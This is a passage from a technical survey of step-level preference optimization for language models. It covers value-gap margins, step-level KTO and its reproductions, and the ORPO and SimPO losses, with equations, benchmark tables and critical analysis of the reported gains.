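| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO did best in every row, without using step labels from GPT-4. Its lead over Step-DPO on MATH was clear for the two weaker models but only 0.3 and 0.5 points for the stronger ones. It also trained on up to 16 pairs per problem, far more than Step-DPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Because the method changes the gradient directly, the paper derives no reward for which the trained policy would be optimal, so the method loses the exactness that made DPO attractive in theory.

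### A margin that grows with the value gap

A different approach keeps sibling pairs and requires a larger preference where the value gap is larger. *CPL* introduced this loss in 2024 under the name Step-APO, and Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, added a scale factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(z-\lambda\big(V(s'_w)-V(s'_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $s'_w$ and $s'_l$ are the texts after the preferred and the rejected step. With $\lambda=0$ the loss is step-level DPO, and with $\lambda=1$ it is Step-APO.

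The derivation starts from the relation between implicit reward and value that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found for single tokens. Solved for the immediate reward of a step, it reads

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-V^*(s')+V^*(s)$$

(*SPPD* prints the two value terms with their signs reversed, but its losses are correct.) Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $V^*(s)$ and leaves the loss above.

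The weight in the gradient is now $w=\sigma(\lambda g-z)$, where $g$ is the value gap. With $\lambda=1$ and the policy's current $z$ of 0.08, the tax pair has a weight of 0.66, compared with 0.48 under step-level DPO. A pair with a gap of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.51. The tax pair's weight is therefore about 1.3 times as large, and this ratio approaches 1.9 as $z$ grows for both pairs.

Even with the margin, the loss has no finite optimum. The derivation applies Bradley-Terry to immediate rewards, and when only the final answer earns a reward, two intermediate steps both earn 0. Under that model, each step would win half of its comparisons with the other, and the loss would be lowest when $z$ equals the value gap, as the theory of the optimal policy requires. Both methods instead label the higher-value step as the winner, so they have the same problem with fixed labels as step-level DPO.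 The margin only makes the policy learn large gaps faster.

The values are approximations too. Yi and colleagues use scores from a released 7-billion-parameter process reward model in place of $V^*$. At $\beta=0.1$, the tax steps differ by 0.75 in measured value but by only 0.195 in $V^*$, so the exact $\lambda$ for this pair would be about 0.26. In practice, they chose $\lambda$ from five settings between 0.1 and 5. They also prove that their training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, but the reward in that proof is a ratio of probabilities and does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

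SPPD draws 10,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, samples a tree of solutions for each, and keeps only pairs of sibling steps whose scores differ by more than 0.5. In one example, the problem is to evaluate $64^2-36^2$. The preferred step finds that the sum of 64 and 36 is 100 and their difference is 28, and scores 0.934. The rejected step multiplies 100 by 28, gets 1,400 instead of 2,800, and scores 0.258. Because of the filter, the largest margin in the data is at most twice the smallest.

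CPL applies its loss to the steps of a plan and takes the values from tree search. The values of right and wrong final steps, which contain the full solution, differ by 2, compared with an average of 0.6 to 0.8 for plan steps, so CPL multiplies the values of final steps by 0.3. A large gap for final steps reflects how close the step is to the answer more than how important the choice was.

Both papers compared the loss with and without the size of the value gap, as SVPO did when it removed the tying term. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without it, then with it.

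| Method | Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 58.3 → 59.5 | 80.2 → 81.7 |
| CPL | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 37.9 → 40.6 | 69.8 → 71.1 |
| SPPD | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 71.0 | 89.4 → 89.8 |
| SPPD | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.8 → 51.2 | 83.2 → 84.8 |

Using the size of the value difference gave better results in all eight comparisons. CPL's gain on MATH is the most convincing, because that test has 5,000 questions, whereas SPPD's has only 500 and a standard error of about 2 points. CPL's loss also did better than plain step-level DPO on all five tests outside mathematics, and gained about six points on a set of 164 programming problems.

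Yi and colleagues also tried using the same margin for every pair. This gave 70.1% on MATH with Qwen and 49.2% with Llama, between the results for no margin and a varying one, so some of the benefit may come from having any margin at all. The varying margin accounts for only a small part of SPPD's overall gain. The whole procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B from 60.0% to 71.0%. Supervised fine-tuning and whole-solution DPO contributed 8.2 points of that increase, and the varying margin contributed 1.4.

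### Size as a measure of trust

These gains are modest, and a value gap estimated from a few rollouts or by an imperfect scorer is uncertain. Several recent methods rely less on the gap's exact size. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) multiplies the whole-answer DPO loss by a weight that depends on a reward model's estimated gap. The gap affects how much a pair counts, but not how strong the model's preference should be when training stops.

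*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets margins using only judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. It uses the implicit reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. The method was designed for whole answers, but it could also work for steps, since a few rollouts can often show which of two value gaps is larger without measuring either accurately.

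In November 2026, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* applied the cautious approach to agents. A model estimates the values of several possible actions, and the difference between the two highest values determines a reliability weight. The policy learns which action is better, "not by how much".

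## Carrying step labels into KTO

KTO scores one text at a time, so a developer with labels for all 16 steps of a solution can train on every step without returning to any prefix to sample an alternative. But the prefix and the normalising constant, which cancel between siblings in DPO, do not cancel in KTO. KTO instead measures each text against a reference point, and the choice of that point matters a good deal.

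### Gains and losses

The reference point comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty. According to the theory, people value an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to some level $z_0$, not by its absolute size. A gain of size $g$ is worth $g^{\alpha}$ to them, and a loss of size $\ell$ is worth $-\lambda\,\ell^{\alpha}$.

Tversky and Kahneman offered people monetary gambles and found median values of $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. An $\alpha$ below 1 makes the second 100 dollars matter less than the first, and $\lambda$ makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

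Ethayarajh and colleagues put the log-ratio between policy and reference model in place of the money. Write $u_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so that the implicit reward is $\beta u_\theta$. The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(u_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-u_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

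where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the power $\alpha$, which makes training numerically unstable, but it keeps the diminishing effect of larger gains and losses.

Loss aversion has largely disappeared from KTO in practice. The weights on good and bad examples are both 1 by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The weights therefore mostly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If nine steps in ten are correct, staying in that range requires a weight of 6 to 9 on each bad step and 1 on each good one.

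The gradient shows how KTO differs from DPO. For a desirable text it is

$$-\beta\,\lambda_D\,\sigma'\big(\beta(u_\theta-z_0)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \sigma'(m)=\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

and for an undesirable one the sign flips and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The slope $\sigma'$ is largest at the reference point, where it equals 1/4, and falls towards zero on both sides. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO gives up on such examples, which helps when the label is a mistake and hurts when the example is merely hard.

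The shape of $\sigma$ seems to matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on general preference data and tested variants of the loss on GSM8K. DPO scored 40.0% and KTO 53.5%. Replacing $\sigma$ with DPO's $\log\sigma$ lowered KTO's score to 42.5%, and replacing it with a straight line lowered the score to 42.0%. The straight line also reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 6.1%.

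### Estimating the reference point

In KTO, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers the policy would write. Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues shift the answers already in the batch by one place, so each question is paired with the answer to a different question. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative result with zero. They avoid the matched answers because people or programs have often selected those for being unusually good or bad.

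KTO's estimate of the reference point is biased, as the KTO paper acknowledges, and it takes an extra pass through the model. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5%, so the reference point is useful but not essential.

Training sends no gradient through $z_0$, so $z_0$ only shifts the log-ratio at which the sigmoid is steepest. Suppose that late in training a good answer has a log-ratio of 20, a bad one has −20, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With $z_0=0$, the sigmoid's slope is 0.105 for both. With $z_0=15$, the slope rises to 0.235 for the good answer and falls to 0.028 for the bad one. A policy that has moved far from the reference model therefore keeps learning from good answers but mostly stops learning from bad ones.

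Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per device in each batch, because a smaller batch gives a poor estimate of the KL term. The software also has to read the examples in a fixed order, which causes a problem if the dataset lists a solution's steps one after another. Shifting the steps by one place is meant to create mismatched pairs, but here it gives each prefix the step after next from the same solution, so the pairs are barely mismatched. Shuffling the steps beforehand avoids this.

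### Correct steps in wrong solutions

Whole-answer KTO has the same credit assignment problem as whole-answer DPO, since an undesirable label lowers the probability of every token in the solution, including those in correct steps. KTO is worse when a right and a wrong solution open with identical text. The opening cancels exactly in DPO's loss, but KTO pushes its probability up in one example and down in the other, possibly in different batches and with different gradient weights.

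At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and every slope is 1/4. With equal weights, each correct solution that contains a step therefore pushes it up by one unit, and each wrong one pushes it down by one unit. If the step's value is $Q$, the average push is $Q-(1-Q)=2Q-1$. The correct sale price has a value of 5/8, so its average push is +0.25. On a hard problem, a correct step with a value of 1/8 gets −0.75, even if no better step exists.

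This still gives the right credit in expectation, and the damage comes from noise, as with whole-answer DPO. The probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1, so pushing every step down by the same amount, in proportion to how often the policy writes it, changes nothing on average. The remaining push on each step is relative to the average step and equals $2(Q-V)$, or twice the advantage.

That argument holds only if the policy wrote the solutions and the developer kept all of them. KTO is attractive partly because it can use records that meet neither condition, such as a log of another model's failures. With such data, a correct step that appears mostly in failed solutions can lose probability for no good reason.

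### Labels for sentences and steps

Step-level KTO treats the prefix as the question and the step as the answer. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, applied this to factual accuracy, with a sentence as the step. Their loss, fKTO, averages the KTO loss over the $n$ sentences of a response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\lambda_i - v(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

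Here $a_i$ is a sentence and $s_i$ is the question plus all earlier sentences. GPT-3.5-Turbo splits each sentence into single claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence is labeled desirable only if the passages support every claim in it. Huang and Chen point out that DPO is harder to apply to sentences, because it would need a rival sentence for each prefix.

The method also keeps the ordinary KTO loss on the whole response, which it labels using a score that combines the accuracy and number of the response's claims. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}$.

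Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, brought the same construction to mathematics in January 2025. For a step $a_h$ after prefix $s_h$, the step-level value is

$$v^{\mathrm{step}}(s_h,a_h)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D^{\mathrm{step}}\,\sigma\big(\beta_{\mathrm{step}}(u_\theta(s_h,a_h)-z_0^{\mathrm{step}})\big) & \text{if the step is correct}\\ \lambda_U^{\mathrm{step}}\,\sigma\big(\beta_{\mathrm{step}}(z_0^{\mathrm{step}}-u_\theta(s_h,a_h))\big) & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

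and the full loss adds an outcome term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}$. A program checks the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges each intermediate step with the known solution in front of it. The step labels therefore measure local correctness, not value.

With two terms, each token gets two pushes. The table shows their sum at the start of training if both terms are equally strong.

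| | In a solution with the right answer | In a solution with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong step | 0 | −2 |

So a correct step in a wrong solution no longer loses probability, but it doesn't gain any either. This cancellation requires the response and step terms to be equally strong, and averaging over steps can easily make them unequal. *FACTALIGN* sets $\beta$ to 0.1 for responses and 0.5 for sentences. With equal class weights, the sentence term pushes each token by $2\times0.5/n$ for every 0.1 from the response term, where $n$ is the number of sentences, so the two are equal at ten sentences. In a rejected response of 30 sentences, the sentence term is only a third as strong as the response term, and an accurate sentence still loses probability on balance.

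### The shirt example with a reference point of 0.1

Suppose the reference point for steps is 0.1, in the same units as the log-ratio, and all class weights are 1. The policy has raised the log-probability of the step with the right tax by 0.4 and lowered that of the step with the wrong tax by 0.4. A third step restates the sale price, and its probability has not changed.

| Step | Label | Log-ratio | Relative to the reference point | Loss at $\beta=0.1$ | Loss at $\beta=0.5$ |
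|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tax of 3 | Good | 0.4 | 0.3 above | 0.493 | 0.463 |
| Add tax of 4 | Bad | −0.4 | 0.5 below | 0.488 | 0.438 |
| Restate that the sale price is 30 | Good | 0 | 0.1 below | 0.502 | 0.512 |

Each row is a separate training example, so a developer who had only the first step could still train on it. The restatement counts as a small loss even though its probability hasn't fallen, because the policy now gives its own next steps a higher probability, on average, than the reference model does.

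The reference point has almost no effect on training here. At $\beta=0.1$ all three slopes are within 0.0002 of 1/4, so each step gets almost the same push as it would with $z_0=0$. To halve the push, a step's log-ratio would have to be 17.6 away from the reference point. The step with the right tax can't rise that far above it, because its log-probability under the reference model is −1.5 and no log-probability exceeds zero, which limits its log-ratio to 1.5. The step with the wrong tax can fall that far below it, but only if its probability drops by a factor of about 40 million.

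For short steps, then, KTO's value function is nearly linear at $\beta=0.1$, like the variant that scored 6.1% on BIG-Bench Hard. KTO also loses most of its protection against wrong labels, which depends on examples with extreme log-ratios contributing little gradient. A larger $\beta$ restores some curvature. At $\beta=0.5$, the gradient on the wrong tax step halves once the step's probability has fallen by a factor of about 30.

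Huang and Chen chose a $\beta$ of 0.5 for a similar reason, since a sentence naturally has a smaller log-ratio than a whole response. In their tests, 0.5 gave a factuality score of 77.1, compared with 75.9 for 0.1 and 75.1 for 1.0. The differences are small, and their sentences are longer than these 10-token steps. Lin and colleagues report a $\beta$ of 0.1 for all their methods.

### What a step's reference point stands for

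The reference point for a whole answer can be divided among its steps. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over complete answers equals the sum of the per-step divergences, each averaged over the prefixes that the policy reaches. In a 20-step solution, a reference point of 0.1 per step corresponds to 2 for the whole answer.

A step's reference point also has a meaning in terms of value. With the value $Q$ as the reward of a step, the optimal policy's log-ratio at prefix $s$ is $u^*(s,a)=Q(s,a)/\beta-\log Z(s)$. The KL divergence at this prefix is the average of $u^*$ over the steps that the optimal policy writes, so it contains the same $\log Z(s)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

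$$\beta\big(u^*(s,a)-z_0(s)\big) = Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^*(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

Subtracting the reference point cancels the normalising constant without a sibling step. The sigmoid's input is then the step's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the steps the current policy would write in the same place.

That standard rises with training. In the shirt example, all other next steps, treated as one option, must have a value of 0.64 for the prefix's value to be 0.625. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy adds the right tax 78% of the time, and its average next step has a value of 0.82. The right tax is then only 0.05 better than that average, while the wrong tax is 0.70 worse.

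All of this requires a separate reference point for each prefix. A batch estimate gives every prefix in the batch the same reference point, so $\log Z(s)$ no longer cancels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for whole answers. Adding a constant to all rewards for one question changes neither the optimal policy nor any preference between its answers, but it does change the values that KTO assigns if the reference point stays fixed. This is more of a problem in step-level training, where every prefix counts as a new question with its own constant. A shared reference point also has to work for both 10-token and 200-token steps.

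The effect on the gradient is small when the sigmoid is nearly linear, as it is for short steps. The effect grows with long steps, a high $\beta$ or many rounds of training.

### A value as the reference point

Rollouts can provide a separate standard for each prefix. The loss below is this reference's own derivation, and it is untested. It uses the measured value of the prefix, $V(s)$, to separate gains from losses. A step is desirable if its value is above $V(s)$ and undesirable if it is below, and the size of the advantage $A(s,a)$ sets its weight:

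$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|A(s,a)|\,\Big(1-\sigma\big(\operatorname{sgn}(A(s,a))\,\beta\,(u_\theta(s,a)-z_0)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a threshold and a weight of this kind as the simplest way to use graded scores in KTO, but leave a full treatment to future work. Here the threshold differs for each prefix. The remaining $z_0$ only controls where the gradient weakens, and it could be zero for short steps.

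The sign and the weight combine in the gradient, because $\sigma'$ is symmetric:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_A = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A(s,a)\,\sigma'\big(\beta(u_\theta(s,a)-z_0)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the slope is 1/4 for every step. If the policy generated the steps, the gradient is then that of ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning with $V(s)$ as the baseline. Later, the slope shrinks for steps whose probability has already changed a lot, so those steps get smaller updates.

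In the shirt example, correctness labels would encourage the step that restates the sale price as much as the step that gets the tax right. The advantage is zero for the restatement and largest for the step that corrects the wrong tax.

The labels need no more rollouts than ordinary value labels, because the value after one step is also the value of the prefix before the next. But the estimates are noisy. With eight rollouts, the right tax would appear no better than its prefix about 18% of the time, and a binary label would turn each of those errors into a full push in the wrong direction. Under $\mathcal{L}_A$ the push is proportional to the estimate, and the errors average out over many steps, at least early in training, but not for a single step that recurs in every epoch of a fixed dataset.

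The loss is not exact and, like step-level DPO with fixed labels, has no finite optimum. A cross-entropy loss with $\sigma(A)$ as a soft label would have one, but it would bring back the $\log\sigma$ shape that lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. It would also miss the true optimum unless the developer knew $Z(s)$. With the advantage as the reward, the target for the right tax in the shirt example is an implicit reward of $0.25-\beta\log Z(s)=0.125$, half the advantage. Estimating $Z(s)$ takes several steps from the same prefix, and a developer who has those could use DPO instead.

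*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps one label for each whole answer but multiplies the log-ratio of every reasoning segment by a weight. Language models first sort the segments into 15 kinds, such as decomposition, retrieval and self-verification. The weight is the probability of moving from one kind to the next in answers with the same label, divided by the probability of the same move in all answers. A move typical of failed answers therefore counts for more in a failed answer.

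This method beat KTO on the main accuracy measure of all five factual test sets, for all three models. Qwen3-8B rose from 35.5% to 37.3% on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, and from 69.3% to 70.7% on science questions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained far more on the science questions, from 28.5% to 39.6%. However, the weights measure how characteristic a pattern is, not whether a segment helped, and they are always positive, so a sound segment in a failed answer still loses probability.

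### Step-KTO's trial

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the training problems, then trained it in three further rounds. In each round, the current policy generated eight solutions to every problem. They dropped problems where all eight were right and added the known solution where all eight were wrong. To keep the comparison fair, they limited each problem to two good and two bad solutions, so that KTO had no more data than the pairwise methods. This gave up one of KTO's main advantages. Each cell shows accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

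| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.4% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Step-KTO | 53.4% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Outcome labels alone account for 7.2 of the 9.8 points that Step-KTO gained. The remaining 2.6 points correspond to 13 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Step-KTO was ahead of KTO in every round, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each round builds on the one before. Its lead was 0.6 and 1.0 points on two 70-billion-parameter models after one round.

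The gap looks much larger on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where Step-KTO reached 47.5% and KTO 35.0%. That set has only 40 problems, so Step-KTO answered 19 correctly and KTO 14. After the first round, Step-KTO had been behind, with 9 correct answers to KTO's 13. On a set of 30 harder problems, the two methods finished with the same score.

The effect of step labels should be clearest in the quality of the reasoning. Lin and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, look for errors in solutions with correct final answers. QwQ found a flawed step in 27.3% of such solutions from the model before training. After three rounds of training, the share was 19.9% with Step-KTO and 21.1% with KTO. If the team tested one solution per problem, about 63 of 316 solutions were flawed with Step-KTO and 64 of 303 with KTO. KTO achieved most of the improvement without step labels, so this test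 provides little evidence that the labels made individual steps sounder.

Step-KTO also beat Step-DPO, by 59.4% to 56.8% after one round. But Step-DPO trains only on first errors, while Step-KTO also has an outcome term. That term may explain much of the lead, since DPO on final answers alone, with an added fine-tuning loss, scored 58.2% in the same round. Step-KTO without its outcome term would have been a fairer comparison with Step-DPO. Later comparisons were less favourable. The Step-KTO loss did not help in tests of PIPA, another preference method, and KTO did poorly in *PRO-Step*.

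### FactAlign and its reproduction

Huang and Chen reported much larger gains for factual writing. Gemma-2B rose from 61.7 to 86.5 on F1@100, which measures both accuracy and the number of supported claims, up to 100. The model mainly learned to write more without becoming less accurate. Its claims per response doubled from 67 to 135, while the share supported by the evidence rose only from 77% to 80%.

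One experiment isolates the effect of the sentence labels. After a single round of training, the score was 77.1 with fKTO and 73.1 with only the response-level loss. The share of supported claims was 78.4% with fKTO and 73.3% without it. Training with fKTO was occasionally unstable, which the paper attributes to how few examples in a batch had sentence labels.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues independently reproduced five such methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). FactAlign's released version of Llama-3-8B scored 2.7 points above the original model (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Huang and Chen had also reported a gain for this model, but a larger one of 7.3 points, on an earlier set of questions.

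Retraining Gemma-2B from the start lowered its score by 2.6 points over three rounds, probably because Amatya and colleagues left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. In the original paper, Huang and Chen also found no gain without that data, and saw the model overfit and repeat itself. Sentence labels on a narrow set of prompts are evidently not enough to train on.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on a common benchmark. FactAlign did not significantly improve results on any of the four test sets. On one set of fact-seeking instructions, its recall, which measures how many supported claims a response contains, fell significantly from 0.68 to 0.65. Amatya and colleagues used small trainable adapters and ran each method once, so they could have missed a modest gain. They also did not compare fKTO with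 plain KTO, so the four-point difference in the original paper is still the only direct evidence for the sentence-level term.

### Computer actions, speech tokens and functions

Siblings are especially hard to obtain when an agent acts on a real computer, because sampling a second action means restoring the machine to its earlier state. *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong et al., 2025) therefore applied the unmodified KTO loss to single actions, with no outcome term. GPT-4o labelled each action good or bad based on the screen before and after it. The prefix was the task, the current screen and the history.

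On WinAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent completed 14.2% of tasks after KTO and 7.1% after supervised fine-tuning, or about 22 tasks against 11. Supervised fine-tuning could use only the good actions, so the comparison shows that bad actions are worth learning from. It does not show that step labels work better than whole-task labels, because no version was trained on whole-task labels. GPT-4o's step labels agreed closely with people's on the first seven actions of a task. They were less reliable on later actions, which depend more on what happened before and are where agents most need the labels.

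In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2025) measured how much data a pairwise method can waste. They studied a Japanese word pronounced *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard". Their speech model generated five readings of each sentence, but only 10.5% of sentences produced both a right and a wrong reading, which DPO needs to form a pair. DPO could use 1,500 samples, while KTO could use 9,000.

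Their method, TKTO, gives every token its own log-ratio, reference point and weight without needing token-level labels. Kotoge and Sasaki train one helper model with KTO on the true labels and another on the same data with the labels swapped. A token's weight depends on how differently the two models predict it. The table gives the share of correct pronunciations for the female Japanese voice and for a similar test in Chinese.

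| Method | Data | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| DPO | Paired | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| KTO | Paired | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| KTO | Unpaired | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| TKTO | Unpaired | 94.9% | 89.8% |

In Japanese, nearly all of the improvement came from the unpaired data. Token-level training added 1.6 points in Japanese and 6.6 in Chinese. The paired samples were fewer and unrepresentative, since they came from borderline sentences on which the model was inconsistent. The same bias could affect step-level DPO, because a prefix yields both a right and a wrong next step only if the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails there.

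Code allows more reliable step labels than any of these tasks. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) applied the Step-KTO loss to programs, with each function as a step. The method, STEP-KTODER, starts from a correct program that a model has rewritten as several functions. The policy fills in the function bodies, and automatically generated unit tests check each one. To isolate a function, the tests run it inside the correct program, with all other functions unchanged. About 83% of the testable functions had at least one valid test, and the loss ignores the rest.

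The step term averages over functions here too. If a failing program has three functions and two are correct, an outcome term with the same $\beta$ is three times as strong on each function as the step term. The correct functions therefore still lose probability, though less than under plain KTO.

Nechnech and colleagues report improvements over plain KTO of 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 7.7% on LiveCodeBench for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 11.3% and 9.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. These gains appear to be relative. The smaller model originally solved 5.4% of BigCodeBench Hard and 5.2% of LiveCodeBench, and a relative improvement of 11.5% on a score near 5.4% is less than one percentage point. On easier benchmarks, the larger model matched or slightly exceeded KTO.

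In the study by Nechnech and colleagues, 1,194 of the 11,397 training programs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the overall tests even though at least one function failed its own. A single outcome label cannot record both results, and removing the step labels in such cases substantially reduced the benefit of step-level training. The researchers also tried replacing the unit tests with a language model's judgements. These agreed moderately with the tests but included too many false failures, so training lowered the probability of functions that worked, and the resulting models were worse.

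## Carrying step signals into ORPO

ORPO compares two texts, as DPO does, so using it on single steps also requires sibling steps. It has no reference model and therefore no implicit reward, so a step's value can act only on the policy's own probabilities. Researchers can use step judgements to choose which whole answers to pair, to choose where two answers branch, or within the odds ratio itself. They have published versions of the first two.

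### The ORPO loss

ORPO averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and turns the average back into a probability:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

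ORPO's loss is the sum of the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer and a second term, weighted by $\lambda$, that falls as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the rejected one.

Hong and colleagues say that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times as likely to generate the answer as not to. That is true only of one-token answers, because ORPO computes the odds from a length-normalised probability. In the shirt example, the policy generates the good step with a probability of 0.33, so the real odds are about 0.5, but the length-normalised probability is 0.90, which gives odds of 8.6. Without the normalisation there would be little reason to use odds, because the probability of a whole answer is so close to zero that its odds are almost equal to it.

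The gradient of the odds-ratio term is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{OR}$ is the odds ratio. The factor in front shrinks once the policy favours the preferred answer. The paper says that the denominators amplify the gradient when an answer's likelihood is low, but the formula does the opposite, since $1/(1-P)$ grows as $P$ rises.

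Hong and colleagues chose odds over probabilities because ORPO does preference training and fine-tuning at the same time, on a model that has not yet adapted to the task. Two probabilities differ more in log odds than in log probability, so an odds-based loss becomes small with a smaller gap between them. The two tax steps, for example, have a log odds ratio of 0.85. With the good step unchanged, the policy's probability of writing the bad step would have to fall from 0.09 to about one in 14,000 for the log of the plain ratio of $P$ to reach the same value. In a test on chat data, training with the plain ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of rejected replies below −4, while training with the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

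With Mistral-7B, Hong and colleagues found that raising the weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered scores on maths, reasoning and information extraction but raised them on roleplay and the humanities. At 0.1, the log-probabilities of the rejected replies did not fall, so at the setting that worked better for maths, ORPO mostly fine-tunes on good answers.

### The link to SimPO

SimPO is another loss without a reference model, and most of the step-level evidence outside DPO and KTO comes from it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability, $\log P_\theta$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, as the reward and require a lead of at least $\gamma$:

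$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, showed how close the two losses are. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. If $\Delta$ is not negative, then

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

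This follows because, with the rejected answer's probability fixed, the left side minus the right is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as the preferred answer's probability rises from there. ORPO's preference term is therefore at most a SimPO loss with no margin and a $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, and the two are nearly equal when $\Delta$ is small.

This effective $\beta$ is higher when the rejected text is more predictable. If its tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, $\beta$ is 2, about what Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. It is 4.7 for the step with the wrong tax, and can be far higher for a step whose tokens have probabilities near 1.

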